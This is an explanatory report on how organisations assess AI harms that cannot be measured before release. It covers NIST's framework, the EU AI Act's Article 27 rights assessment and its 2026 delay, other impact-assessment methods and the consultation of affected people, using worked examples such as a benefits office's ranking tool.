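# Managing societal and ethical harms of AI that cannot be measured before release

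## Why some harms of AI cannot be measured in advance

Risk management means working out what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be, and deciding what to do about it. Engineers, insurers and food inspectors have worked this way for decades, and governments and companies now do the same for artificial intelligence. Standards differ in detail, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes five core stages. An organisation plans by deciding what the system is for and how much risk is too much, identifies what could go wrong, analyses how likely and how serious each possibility is, evaluates the results against the criteria it chose at the start, and mitigates until the remaining risk is acceptable.

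The routine depends on measurement, and testers can measure many harms of AI before release. For example, they can count how often a chatbot gives a wrong drug dose or prints a stranger's phone number. The routine is poorly suited to societal and ethical harms. A societal harm damages groups, institutions or public life, and nobody can detect it by examining a single user or output. An ethical harm is a wrong done to people, such as a loss of dignity, autonomy or fair treatment, and it may cause no measurable loss. Many of these harms have no accepted metric, but the company still has to decide whether to release the product.

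### What the calculation needs

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023. *Framing Risk* (2023), the chapter that sets out the framework's basic terms, defines risk as a combination of the probability of an event and the size of its consequences. The harm can affect a person, a group, an organisation, society or the planet.

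Other definitions of risk are also used. ISO 31000, the general risk standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including good effects. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety, defines it as the probability and severity of harm to people. Ziosi and colleagues prefer the safety definition for advanced AI. The choice matters because, under ISO 31000, a firm whose hiring tool turns away good candidates could list its own bad press as the risk, rather than the harm to those candidates, and still follow the standard.

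Take an invented but ordinary case. A hospital wants software that turns doctors' dictation into written notes, and its managers worry about wrong drug doses. Staff run the software on 5,000 recorded dictations and find 10 wrong doses, a rate of 0.2%. The hospital produces 40,000 notes a year, so it should expect about 80 wrong doses. Pharmacists catch 19 errors out of 20, which leaves 4 that reach a patient. If each of those costs $6,000 in extra treatment, the risk is

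40,000 × 0.002 × 0.05 × $6,000 = $24,000 a year.

A confirmation screen that removes three quarters of the errors would save $18,000, so the hospital should buy it if it costs $10,000. These figures are uncertain. Ten errors in a sample of 5,000 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 0.37%, which means between 2 and 7 patients a year. At the low end of that range, the screen would cost more than it saves. But the hospital knows how uncertain the figures are, and it can test more dictations to narrow the range.

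That sum depends on several conditions. Everyone agrees on what a wrong dose is, and the test dictations resemble the ones to come. Each error is confined to one note, so errors can be added up across notes, and the damage shows within days. Meat inspection in the European Union has similar advantages. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) explains that the inspectors' concern is public health and that they can look for bacteria such as salmonella. Even so, EU countries under identical rules measure and evaluate the risks of meat quite differently, and AI has fewer of these advantages.

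### Five reasons the numbers go missing

Some harms come from how a system is used rather than from the model itself. Suppose a law firm buys a program to summarise documents, and a benefits office buys the same program to decide which claimants' files staff will open. The summaries are equally good in both places, but if one omits a key sentence at the benefits office, no one may read the original file, and a family can lose the money it needs for rent. NIST notes that developers often lack information about how customers will use a system, and that customers may not recognise that their own use brings risks the developer never considered. Methods for foreseeing misuse are also immature, according to Ziosi and colleagues, because what an advanced system can do depends on its prompts, the tools attached to it and the surrounding software. They add that most organisations do not systematically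 list the ways people could misuse their systems.

Other harms appear only at scale, when many organizations use the same system. If a town's ten employers each screen applicants with a different program, and each program independently rejects one good applicant in ten, the chance that all ten reject a given good applicant is 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion. If all ten employers instead buy the same program, and it makes the same mistake about the same person every time, one good applicant in ten cannot get a job anywhere in town. Real towns would fall between these extremes. The difference depends on who else buys the program, so a tester who examines only the program sees a 10% error rate in either case.

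A harm can also build up too slowly for any test to detect. Trainee radiologists learn by reading thousands of scans. If software takes over the easy ones, trainees get less practice, and their lack of skill may become apparent ten years later, when the senior staff have retired and the software cannot read a scan. A four-week trial would miss this harm and would probably find that everyone works faster. NIST describes such risks as latent at one point in a system's life and liable to grow later.

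People also disagree about whether some effects of AI are harms at all. Suppose a company sells a chatbot that imitates a dead mother, based on her old messages. Her daughter finds it comforting, but her son thinks it insults their mother. They can agree on every word the chatbot wrote and how often the daughter used it, and still disagree about whether it did any harm. Similar disputes arise in government. A notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) of the AI RMF records that the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told the agency to remove references to misinformation; diversity, equity and inclusion; and climate change. That instruction concerns which harms the framework should cover, which no test result could settle.

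Finally, a harm may go unmeasured because nobody has thought of it. The chemists who developed chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930 wanted a gas that was neither poisonous nor flammable, and these gases passed the tests that people had thought to run. More than 40 years later, in 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that the gases could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere.

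EU lawmakers have had a milder version of this experience with AI. The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains a list of banned practices, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added systems that are meant to produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, or that foreseeably do so and lack reasonable safeguards. Lawmakers cited technological and social developments since 2024, including the widespread use of such systems. Fake nude images were already well known in 2024, so lawmakers had probably underestimated how far and how fast the tools would spread, which makes this partly a harm of scale.

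### Risk, uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance

Most later writers start from the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), he used "risk" for cases where people can work out the odds, either by reasoning, as with dice, or from records of many similar cases. For example, no one can predict which champagne bottles will burst in the cellar, but the proportion is so steady that the maker can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. He used "uncertainty" for situations with no group of similar cases to count, such as a manufacturer's decision to build a bigger factory. The manufacturer may be confident in the decision but has no record of how often such judgements prove right. The hospital's dictation errors are a risk in Knight's sense, since their rate can be estimated from records, but a country's first experience of AI companions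 for teenagers is much closer to uncertainty.

Many statisticians have rejected the distinction. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued between the two world wars that a probability is a degree of belief, shown by the odds at which a person would bet. People can put a number on anything this way, but some numbers deserve more trust than others. A second team could repeat the hospital's test and get roughly the same answer. Two experts betting on what AI companions will do to teenagers' friendships could choose odds that differ by a factor of a hundred, and nobody could show in advance that either had made a mistake.

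Fry, who draws on the regulation scholar Julia Black, makes a Knightian argument that "risk" is the wrong word for certain AI technologies because they present deep uncertainties, in which neither the probability nor the impact of a bad outcome can be calculated. Fry also argues that any definition of risk involves a judgement about whose interests matter, and that this judgement tends to disadvantage marginalised groups. Defenders of risk-based regulation fairly reply that regulators have limited time and need some way to decide how to use it. Whether harm can be calculated seems to depend more on the particular harm than on the technology as a whole. For example, it is possible to calculate how often the dictation software gets a dose wrong, but not how it may change the way doctors listen to their patients.

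In the *Nature* article *Keep It Complex* (2010), Andy Stirling, a science policy researcher at the University of Sussex, further distinguishes four conditions by how much people know about the likelihoods of outcomes and how much they know about the outcomes themselves.

| | Outcomes clear and agreed | Outcomes unclear or in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihoods well founded | Risk | Ambiguity |
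| Likelihoods poorly founded | Uncertainty | Ignorance |

Ambiguity is the least familiar of these. Under ambiguity people divide up the outcomes differently, or disagree about which ones are bad, and they can do so even when the event is certain or has already happened. Stirling's complaint is that governments press their advisers to treat all four conditions as risk, because a single figure is easier to act on and to defend. He recommends different tools for each: scenarios and sensitivity tests under uncertainty, open deliberation under ambiguity, and monitoring and reversible commitments under ignorance. (He is also a defender of the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that a lack of proof should not hold up protection.)

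The reasons for missing numbers fit this scheme fairly well. Harm that comes from use is mostly a case of uncertainty, because we can list what might go wrong in a benefits office but don't know how many such offices will buy the program or what they will do with it. Harm at scale is also a case of uncertainty once somebody has seen the mechanism. The arithmetic in the example of the ten employers is easy, but we don't know how many of them will choose the same supplier. Slow harm is uncertainty that can become risk over time if someone collects the data. The disagreement about the imitation parent is ambiguity, and harm nobody has thought of is ignorance.

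The category a harm belongs to can change. Refrigerant gases stopped being a case of ignorance in 1974, and decades of atmospheric measurement then brought them much closer to ordinary risk. A harm can also become harder to measure. For example, a regulator may have a workable count of misinformation until a new government disputes the definition.

### Three ways to lack a measure

To decide what to do, an organisation needs more than the reason the numbers are missing. It also helps to ask which of three states the measurement is in.

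Some harms cannot be measured in advance because no metric exists yet. For example, people who ask a chatbot to settle every quarrel may lose the habit of settling quarrels themselves. Further research could perhaps give psychologists a test for that habit, but developers currently have no agreed test to run. Even when a metric exists, it may fail to capture the concept it is meant to measure, a problem researchers discuss as construct validity.

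In other cases, a metric exists but the harm can be measured only after release. For example, a tutoring app might widen the gap between rich and poor pupils. Exams already measure this gap, but the app's effect on it depends on which families pay for the app and how schools respond, which the developer cannot observe before launch. Until then, the developer can choose the exam, record the current gap and plan to measure it again after release.

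The last case is disagreement over what a measure should count, which can arise even when plenty of data is available before release. Suppose a lender tests a tool on 100 applicants from each of two neighbourhoods. In one neighbourhood 60 of them would repay a loan, and in the other 40 would. A tool that predicts repayment perfectly would approve 60 and 40. An auditor who counts wrong decisions would find no bias, but one who counts approvals would find a gap of 20 percentage points. More data would not settle their disagreement, because it is about whether a lender should answer for differences in income that it did not cause.

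Organisations that mix up these cases waste effort. If a firm treats the lending dispute as a missing metric, it will commission a study that adds a third number without settling the dispute. If it treats a missing metric as something to measure after release, it will store logs for years without knowing what to look for in them. A harm can also belong to two cases. For example, the lending tool's long-run effect on the poorer neighbourhood is open to dispute and cannot be observed at launch. A harm that nobody has thought of belongs to none of the cases, because an organisation has to identify a harm before it can ask how to measure it.

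### NIST's list of measurement challenges

NIST gives seven challenges in measuring the risks of AI:

- Third-party software, hardware and data: a supplier and its customer may use different risk metrics, and the supplier may not disclose its own.
- Emergent risks: organisations need to identify and track new risks as they arise, and to consider how to measure them.
- Reliable metrics: experts have reached no consensus on robust and verifiable methods. People can oversimplify a metric, game it, or overlook differences between the groups and settings to which they apply it.
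- Stages of the life cycle: a measurement early in a system's life may give a different result from a later one.
- Real-world settings: results from a laboratory may differ from what happens in operation.
- Inscrutability: the system may be opaque, or its developers may have documented it poorly.
- Human baseline: judging a system that replaces human work requires a figure for how well humans do it, and such figures are hard to standardise because AI systems perform tasks differently.

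NIST's list mixes difficulties that effort could reduce with others that it could not. Suppliers could soon disclose their metrics if their customers insisted, but disclosure would not let a laboratory test reproduce a labour market. The list has no separate entry for open disagreement about what counts as harm, although NIST does observe that the people who build AI and those who deploy it may see its risks differently. The omission matters because disagreement is the one obstacle that better measuring instruments cannot reduce.

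NIST warns that being unable to measure a risk does not imply that an AI system poses either a high or a low risk. Many firms score their risks by likelihood and severity on a grid known as a risk matrix, and keep the scores in a spreadsheet. Most spreadsheet programs treat a blank cell as zero when multiplying, so a harm that nobody could score drops to the bottom of the list even though nobody decided that it was small. Treating every unmeasured harm as grave is also a mistake. It would stop nearly everything, because any product with millions of users has some effect that no one has measured. NIST also concedes that, while questions about how much risk is tolerable remain open, a risk management framework may be "not yet readily applicable" in some settings.

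### The main frameworks in late 2026

A few documents, most of them voluntary, govern how organisations manage these harms. NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023 and added a companion profile for generative AI in July 2024 (NIST, *AI Risk Management Framework* page). On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) opened a draft successor to public comment, called the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, where SI stands for "super intelligence".

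The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and, in Fry's summary, to estimate how likely those risks are under both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. This duty was due to apply from August 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the 2026 amendment postponed it to December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring and education, and to August 2028 for products under Annex I, which lists existing EU product-safety laws. The EU's reasons included the late arrival of technical standards that were supposed to show providers how to comply. National authorities were also behind schedule, but the duty to estimate risks was postponed partly because agreed methods were not ready.

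The timetable for most of the Act's other duties did not change. The law firm Steptoe notes that the amendment does not suspend the existing prohibitions or the duties on makers of general-purpose models. According to FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, the European Commission's AI Office has had its full powers of investigation and enforcement since 2 August 2026. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, gives 2 December 2026 as the starting date for the new bans. One transparency duty was delayed for providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text. They had until 2 December 2026 to comply if their systems were on the market before 2 August 2026.

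ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish two relevant standards. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages its AI work as a whole, and ISO/IEC 42005 covers how to assess one system's impact on people and society. Ziosi and colleagues class 42001 among the standards that mainly address narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task. The large AI companies also write safety frameworks, which concentrate on severe dangers such as help with weapons or cyberattacks and offer much less on social harm.

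| Framework | Who issues it | Whom it binds | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI RMF | NIST | Nobody; voluntary | Version 1.0 dates from 2023; draft successor open for comment |
| EU AI Act | European Parliament and Council | Providers and deployers of AI in the EU | In force; bans and general-purpose model duties apply; high-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (GPAI Code) | European Commission, from a text by independent experts | Model developers that sign it, as a way to show compliance with the AI Act | In use since its publication in July 2025; its Safety and Security chapter covers the most capable models |
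| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC | Organisations that adopt it or promise it by contract | Published 2023; auditors can certify compliance |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | ISO and IEC | Nobody; guidance | Published 2025 |
| Company safety frameworks | Individual AI developers | The company itself; signatories of the GPAI Code's Safety and Security chapter must have one | In use; each company revises its own |

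## Describing the setting and the way harm would come about

A phone company could use software that recognises dialects to connect callers with agents from their own region. If the software misidentifies a dialect, the caller hears an unfamiliar accent. Asylum authorities can use the same kind of software to check whether applicants come from the country they name. *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study by the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights, includes an expert's warning that officials will presume an applicant is lying if the system fails to recognise the dialect. The software may make as many mistakes in one setting as in the other, but in the asylum office those mistakes become evidence against applicants.

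Before anyone can say much about a system's risk, someone has to write down where it will run, who will use it and what will happen to people as a result. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Andrew Selbst and colleagues argued that programmers learn to prize code that works anywhere, and so lose sight of the conditions that made it work in its original setting. They called this problem the portability trap.

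### What a description contains

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework that lists what its users should do, puts this work under the heading "Map". The 18 items under Map fall into five groups: the context, the type of system, its expected benefits and costs, the parts from other suppliers, and the effects on people and society. NIST does not intend the items as a checklist, and an organisation can take them in any order.

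They are easier to follow with a case. Take an invented benefits office that pays 20,000 claimants and has enough staff to review 1,000 files a year. Its managers want software that ranks claimants by how likely they are to be receiving too much money, so that staff can start at the top of the list. A useful description would cover at least the following:

- Purpose: to find overpayments sooner. The description should also rule things out, such as using the rank as proof of fraud.
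- Users: caseworkers who see a claimant's rank but not the reasons for it, and who fit reviews around their other work.
- People affected: the claimants, but also their children, their landlords, and people who are entitled to benefits and have not yet applied.
- Institution: the office suspends payment if a claimant does not send documents within 14 days, and an appeal takes four months.
- Assumptions: that past reviews show who receives too much, that claimants open their post, and that caseworkers will overrule the rank when the file gives them reason to.
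- Alternatives without AI: choosing files at random, or sending claimants a text message each month to remind them to report changes in their earnings.

A team can easily leave out the entry on the institution, because the 14-day rule is older than the software and no one on the project wrote it. Yet that rule may matter more than anything in the model. A team can also easily skip the alternatives once it has a budget for software, although NIST wants the results of Map to help the organisation decide whether it needs AI at all. After Map, managers should know enough to make a first decision on whether to go ahead.

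Carefully describing how harm would come about can lead to changes in the product. One deployer told FRA that a tool for assessing children's reading might underrate those who speak another language at home, since they may not know certain words or references. Checking whether the software worked correctly on average would not have revealed this problem. The deployer asked the provider to adjust the texts and to let schools register these children as second-language learners.

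Under the Map function, NIST also wants organisations to record the likelihood and magnitude of each effect they identify. For many social effects nobody has either figure, but a team can still describe how the harm would happen.

### A harm as a chain of steps

A harm scenario is more useful if it starts with something the system does and traces the consequences step by step to a person or an institution. A common entry in risk documents, "The tool may be biased," omits what would happen, to whom, and how anyone would notice.

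At the benefits office, the harm starts with old records. Suppose the office has 1,000 claimants who each hold several short-term jobs and 1,000 who each hold one steady job, and that 10% of each group is overpaid. Caseworkers have long distrusted irregular wages, so they have reviewed 300 files from claimants with several jobs, finding 30 overpayments, and only 100 from claimants with one job, finding 10. If the developer labels every unreviewed file as correct, the training data will show an overpayment rate of 3% for people with several jobs (30 out of 1,000) and 1% for people with one (10 out of 1,000). The software will learn to treat people with several jobs as three times as risky, although the true rates are equal.

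The office could catch this mistake before launch by dividing each group's overpayments by the number of its files that staff opened, which gives 10% for both groups. This works only if staff picked files roughly at random within each group. If nobody catches the mistake, the following could happen.

| Step | What the office could observe before launch | What it could observe after launch | What would stay hidden |
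|---|---|---|---|
| The tool ranks people with several jobs too high | Ranks on old files, compared with a random sample of reviews | Ranks and review results for each group | Overpayments in files that nobody opens |
| Caseworkers treat a high rank as a sign of fraud | Staff decisions on mock files, with the ranks switched around | Decisions on similar files with different ranks | What a caseworker would have decided without the rank |
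| The office suspends payment while it waits for documents | Its own rules, and the length of past suspensions | Payment records | Very little |
| A family falls behind with the rent and loses its home | What happened to families after earlier suspensions | Eviction records and follow-up interviews | Whether this family would have lost its home anyway |
| Other people hear about it and stop claiming | Almost nothing | Surveys, and any fall in the number of claims | Which people stayed away, and why |

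A standard fairness test covers only the top row. Further down the table, the harm gets worse and the evidence gets weaker. The last row concerns people who never enter the office's records. In the data, a person who is entitled to help but does not ask for it looks the same as a person who does not need it.

Tracing the chain also helps the team see where to intervene. The office could keep paying claimants until a review ends, which would prevent most of the evictions without changing the software. It would lose some money because overpayments would run a few weeks longer, but it could estimate the loss from its own records. A team that had written "bias" in its risk document would probably have worked on the model instead.

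Real harms seldom follow a simple chain of events. In this case, the results of new reviews would go back into the training data, so the tool would send staff to people with several jobs, staff would find more overpayments among them, and the next version would rank them higher still. Several causes can also combine. A family might cope with a suspended payment in most months, but not in the month when the landlord raises the rent. One remedy is to also work backwards from the eviction and list what could cause it, including causes unrelated to software. A chain can later serve as the basis for an estimate, but it is worth writing even if nobody makes one.

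### How much of the system to assess

Only one of the five steps in the table happens inside the software. That is the main argument for assessing the whole arrangement of software, staff, rules and institutions, which researchers call a sociotechnical system. Harm that comes from the way these parts interact can remain even if each supplier makes its own part safer.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal supports this view. During the 2010s the tax authority used a risk model to select applications for staff to check, and a foreign nationality raised an applicant's score. Officials also reclaimed a full year's allowance over small paperwork errors, and for years the courts allowed this. The scandal affected tens of thousands of families, many of whom fell deep into debt, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. Removing nationality from the model would have made the selection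 fairer, but the families it selected would still have faced ruinous repayments.

Model developers reply that they cannot assess uses they cannot see. A company that sells a general-purpose model to thousands of customers does not know that one of them is a benefits office, let alone that the office has a 14-day rule. NIST accepts the factual part of this argument, noting that those in charge of one part of an AI system's life often cannot fully see the others. Deployers can have the same problem. An asylum authority that uses AI to find security-related information in interviews told FRA that it sends its reports to the security services and never hears back.

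The reply is true, but it is a reason to divide the assessment among several organisations and does not show that checking the model is enough. The developer of the benefits tool can test the ranking and disclose where it performs badly. The office knows its rules and can monitor its staff. The developer also knows which other offices have bought the tool but cannot readily see what happens to claimants in each, so a regulator or independent researchers need to compare the effects across offices.

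EU law already divides some of the work in this way. Under Article 13 of the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must give deployers information about accuracy, performance for particular groups and foreseeable misuse. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) amends the Act to specify that when a customer turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one, the original provider must tell the customer about known limitations and failure modes. However, the provider escapes this duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, and a sentence in the terms of use may be enough.

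A more practical objection is that a sociotechnical assessment has no natural end. Housing policy, wages and family law all affect whether a suspended payment leads to an eviction, and no benefits office can study all of them. A reasonable limit is to trace each chain of events to its effect on someone's life, but closely examine only the steps that the developer or deployer could change. The benefits office, for example, would closely examine how it decides when to stop payments, because it can change that but not the housing market.

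### The assessment that Article 27 requires

Article 27 of the AI Act makes part of this a legal duty by requiring some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The duty covers the high-risk uses in Annex III, except critical infrastructure such as electricity supply. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, the European Commission's online copy of the provision, it applies to public bodies and to private companies that provide public services. It also applies to any deployer that uses AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. A private employer that screens job applicants with AI has no such duty unless it provides a public service, even though Annex III lists hiring as a high-risk use.

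The assessment must set out:

- the deployer's own process in which the system will run;
- how long and how often the deployer will use it;
- the kinds of people and groups that its use is likely to affect;
- the specific risks of harm to those people, in light of what the provider has disclosed;
- how humans will oversee the system;
- what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including its arrangements for governance and complaints.

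The deployer must finish this assessment before first using the system and update it when any of these points changes. In similar cases, it may rely on an earlier assessment or on one by the provider. It then sends the results to the national market surveillance authority, using a template from the Commission's AI Office. The public can see only a summary in an EU database, and FRA notes exceptions for policing, migration, asylum and border control.

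One strength of Article 27 is that the benefits office would have to write most of the description above, since the list begins with the deployer's own process. But the article does not require the office to explain how a risk would turn into harm, so "risk of discrimination against part-time workers" might pass. It also sets no level of risk at which the office must stop, and the authority receives the results but does not have to approve them. Consultation is optional too. According to the recital that explains the article, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, deployers "could involve" representatives of affected groups and outside experts.

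Some systems will not undergo the assessment. Article 6(3) lets a provider declare that a system in a high-risk area poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only "a preparatory task". FRA found that some people who worked with the same system disagreed about how to classify it. A tool that ranks individual claimants should not qualify for this exemption, because the Act treats any Annex III system that profiles people as high-risk. A tool that sorts claimants' documents might qualify, even though it could lose a payslip that a family needs.

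### What the AI Omnibus changed

The European Parliament and Council's 2026 amendment, widely known as the AI Omnibus, replaces two paragraphs of Article 27 but does not change which deployers must do the rights assessment. Previously, this assessment had to "complement" the data protection impact assessment that EU privacy law already requires. Now, where the privacy assessment meets one of the article's obligations, the deployer may refer to it or copy in the relevant parts. The AI Office's template must allow for this.

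The larger change postpones the high-risk rules, which delays Article 27 by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. *Rewriting the rules of AI* (Fazlioglu, 2026) reports that the Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

If a system is already in use before December 2027, the high-risk rules apply to it only after a significant change in its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. So the benefits office could launch its tool in November 2027 and wait almost three years before the Act required an assessment. A private insurer that launched an Annex III system at the same time might never need one if it didn't change the design significantly.

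The official reason for the delay is that technical standards and national authorities were running late. The Commission also missed its February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. It released a draft on 19 May, about eleven weeks before the rules were due to apply (Duball, 2026, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Niestadt, 2026), reports the Commission's estimate that changing the timeline would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. Small firms understandably wanted standards and practical guidance before the rules applied.

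Critics answer that the EU should have fixed the late guidance instead of changing the law. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by European Digital Rights (EDRi) and eight other groups, argues that the delay lets systems affect people at work, in public services and in policing for longer without the full safeguards. *AI Omnibus* (2026), by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), adds that providers now have a reason to rush products to market before December 2027 to avoid the rules. The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment of the proposal because it considered the amendments technical. As a result, the debate had an estimate of how much businesses would save but no comparable estimate of how much the delay might harm other people.

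Missing standards are a better reason to delay some duties than others. A provider that must prove its system is accurate and robust needs to know which tests will count. A benefits office can write down its 14-day rule and list the people it might harm without a technical standard, although it needs the provider's information and the official template. The EU could perhaps have kept the original date for Article 27 and postponed the technical requirements. Privacy and equality laws still apply during the delay, so claimants have some protection, but those laws do not require the full assessment.

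EDRi also fears that deployers will use the new cross-references to pass off a privacy assessment as a rights assessment. The wording does not permit this, because a deployer can reuse only what already meets an obligation under Article 27, but the fear is still plausible. A privacy assessment of the benefits tool would cover whether the office may lawfully use wage records and whether it stores them securely. Even if the office met both requirements, its suspension rule could still cause people to be evicted.

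### Three other ways to assess impact

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a questionnaire for federal departments that fully or partly automate administrative decisions. Officials answer roughly a hundred questions about the project, the decision, the data and the safeguards. Their answers produce a score that places the system at one of four levels, and each level has its own requirements, such as those for expert review, explanations and human involvement. Departments must also publish the results.

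Unlike Article 27, a score has definite consequences, but they can be odd. Suppose a benefits tool scores 55% on the risk questions, which puts it at Level III, where a person must make the final decision. If officials score at least 80% on the questions about safeguards, a 15% deduction applies and the tool drops to Level II, where the department may fully automate the decision. Good answers about data quality and consultation can therefore remove the requirement for a human decision-maker, even if those safeguards do nothing to prevent an eviction.

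The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted the HUDERIA methodology in November 2024. It is a voluntary method for assessing an AI system's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The team starts with the context, looking for risk factors in the field where the system will be used, in its design and in its deployment. They then engage with affected people, judge each possible harm by its scale, scope, reversibility and probability, and write a plan to reduce it. This is slower than filling in a questionnaire and produces no score for managers to act on. But it comes closest to tracing how a harm would come about, and it can cover effects on courts or elections that an assessment of individual rights might miss.

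ISO/IEC 42005 gives any organisation that develops or uses AI guidance on when to assess a system, who should take part and what to record, including intended uses, foreseeable misuse, affected people, benefits and harms. A company that adopts ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard, has to assess the impact of its systems and can use 42005 to do so. The guidance has the advantage of fitting into the company's existing routines. The company decides how much harm is acceptable and need not publish anything.

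| Instrument | Who uses it | What it asks for | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 27 assessment | Public bodies and some private deployers in the EU | Process, people affected, risks, oversight, response to harm | A completed template for the authority |
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Canadian federal departments | Answers to set questions about risks and safeguards | A published score, and requirements that depend on it |
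| HUDERIA | Any organisation that chooses to | Context, the views of affected people, severity and probability of harm | A judgement of each risk and a plan to reduce it |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Any organisation that chooses to | Uses, misuse, affected people, benefits and harms | An internal record |

An office that wanted to understand its benefits tool would learn most from HUDERIA. A scored questionnaire would probably work better for a government that wanted to make sure hundreds of offices did at least some assessment. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, takes public authorities through the Article 27 assessment in five phases, in an attempt to combine depth with routine.

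### How assessments fail

The limited evidence on current practice is discouraging. FRA drew on 38 interviews with providers, deployers and experts about systems in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. None of the providers or deployers assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. The sample is too small to represent the whole market, and the interviews took place between summer 2024 and early 2025, before anyone had to carry out such assessments. Still, these organisations were willing to talk to a human rights agency about their AI, so others may well do worse.

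Many descriptions are so general that they would fit any system. One school told parents in a letter that its AI analyses of children's reading were "completely objective", and it gave them no formal way to complain about the results. A deployer in the asylum field described respect for the right to asylum as an unspoken premise of its system. A simple check is to replace the organisation's name with another's. If the description of the benefits tool still reads correctly for a tax office, it is too vague to show that a family loses its income when documents are late.

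Assessments can also come too late. Article 27 requires one before first use, so an office can comply a week before launch, after it has signed the contract and trained its staff. By then, the office is unlikely to act on a finding that text messages would work better. Canada's rules are better on timing because departments must complete the questionnaire during design and again before the system goes live. Even an early assessment may not change anything. One employer told FRA that measuring its system for bias by gender and age had raised awareness but changed none of its processes or policies. An assessment should therefore list the decisions that remain open, and be updated later to show which of them it changed.

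Teams also tend to imagine only the harms they already know how to test for. The people FRA interviewed talked readily about data protection and often about bias, for which they had staff and methods. None of those in public benefits mentioned the right to social security, none in education the right to education, and none in law enforcement the presumption of innocence. A benefits office that thinks this way will check its ranking for bias and its database for leaks, but leave the step where a person's payments stop out of its written account of the harm.

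A list of rights can help a team consider harms it might otherwise miss. One expert told FRA that their organisation uses a model with questions about 50 fundamental rights. The organisation first asks what the system does and where, so that it can drop the rights that are not relevant. A team could wrongly drop the right to housing at this stage because the software seems unrelated to housing. It is much less likely to do so if it has already written out how the ranking could lead to the eviction.

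## Consulting the people affected and outside experts

The description of the invented benefits office included the assumption that claimants open their post. Staff would struggle to check this from their desks. A claimant who rents a room in a shared house could explain that letters disappear from the hall table, and a debt adviser could add that people who owe money often stop opening official envelopes. Either would give the office a reason to reconsider its 14-day rule.

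### Two reasons to consult

One reason to consult people outside a project is that they know things its developers do not. NIST's *Measure*, part of a playbook of suggestions that accompanies the AI RMF, notes that users and other affected people can often describe a system's risks best. Another reason is that claimants would bear a risk they did not choose, which entitles them to a say in whether the office takes it. In a brief on Amsterdam, the Munich ethics institute IEAI (2025) calls participation a fundamental right of citizens as well as a benefit to them.

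An office may consult people to get information or because they have a right to a say, and the two reasons can lead to different decisions. Suppose a benefits office interviews claimants and hears nothing new after the twelfth. If it only wanted information, it can stop. If claimants have a right to a say, the thirteenth has as much right as the first, and the office needs some way to represent them all. An academic who studies automated benefits may know more than any claimant, but she has no special right to a say because her own income isn't at risk. An office that confuses the two reasons may treat a panel of academics as a substitute for consulting claimants.

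The more disputed reason for consulting affected people is that they are entitled to a say. Officials can reply that claimants already have a vote, and that a small unelected group should not overrule elected representatives. But claimants are a minority in most places, and the software that ranks them is rarely an election issue. For private products, the case for giving people a say depends largely on whether they can refuse the product. Someone who dislikes a chatbot can close it, but a job applicant can't opt out of an employer's screening software without giving up the chance of the job.

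### What the frameworks ask for

NIST covers consultation in several places but leaves organisations a lot of discretion. Govern 5 calls for processes to collect outside feedback on a system's effects and to build "adjudicated feedback" into the design, meaning feedback that someone, possibly the organisation itself, has already assessed. Measure 1.3 includes affected communities among those to consult, but only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so a company that tolerates more risk may consult less. Under Measure 3.3, users and affected communities should have ways to report problems and appeal outcomes, which matters mostly after release.

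Measure 4.1, on how an organisation measures risk, mentions consulting "domain experts and other end users". The end users of the benefits tool are caseworkers, not claimants, so an office could follow the wording of 4.1 without speaking to any claimants, although the playbook also recommends hearing from affected people.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), or GPAI Code, is looser still. Under Measure 3.1, companies gather information about a risk from sources other than the model itself. The measure lists eight methods, starting with web searches and literature reviews. The last two are expert interviews and panels, and lay interviews, surveys, community consultations and similar research into effects on people, including vulnerable groups. But "such as" introduces the list and "and/or" joins its items, so a company could search the web and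 read the literature without speaking to any member of the public.

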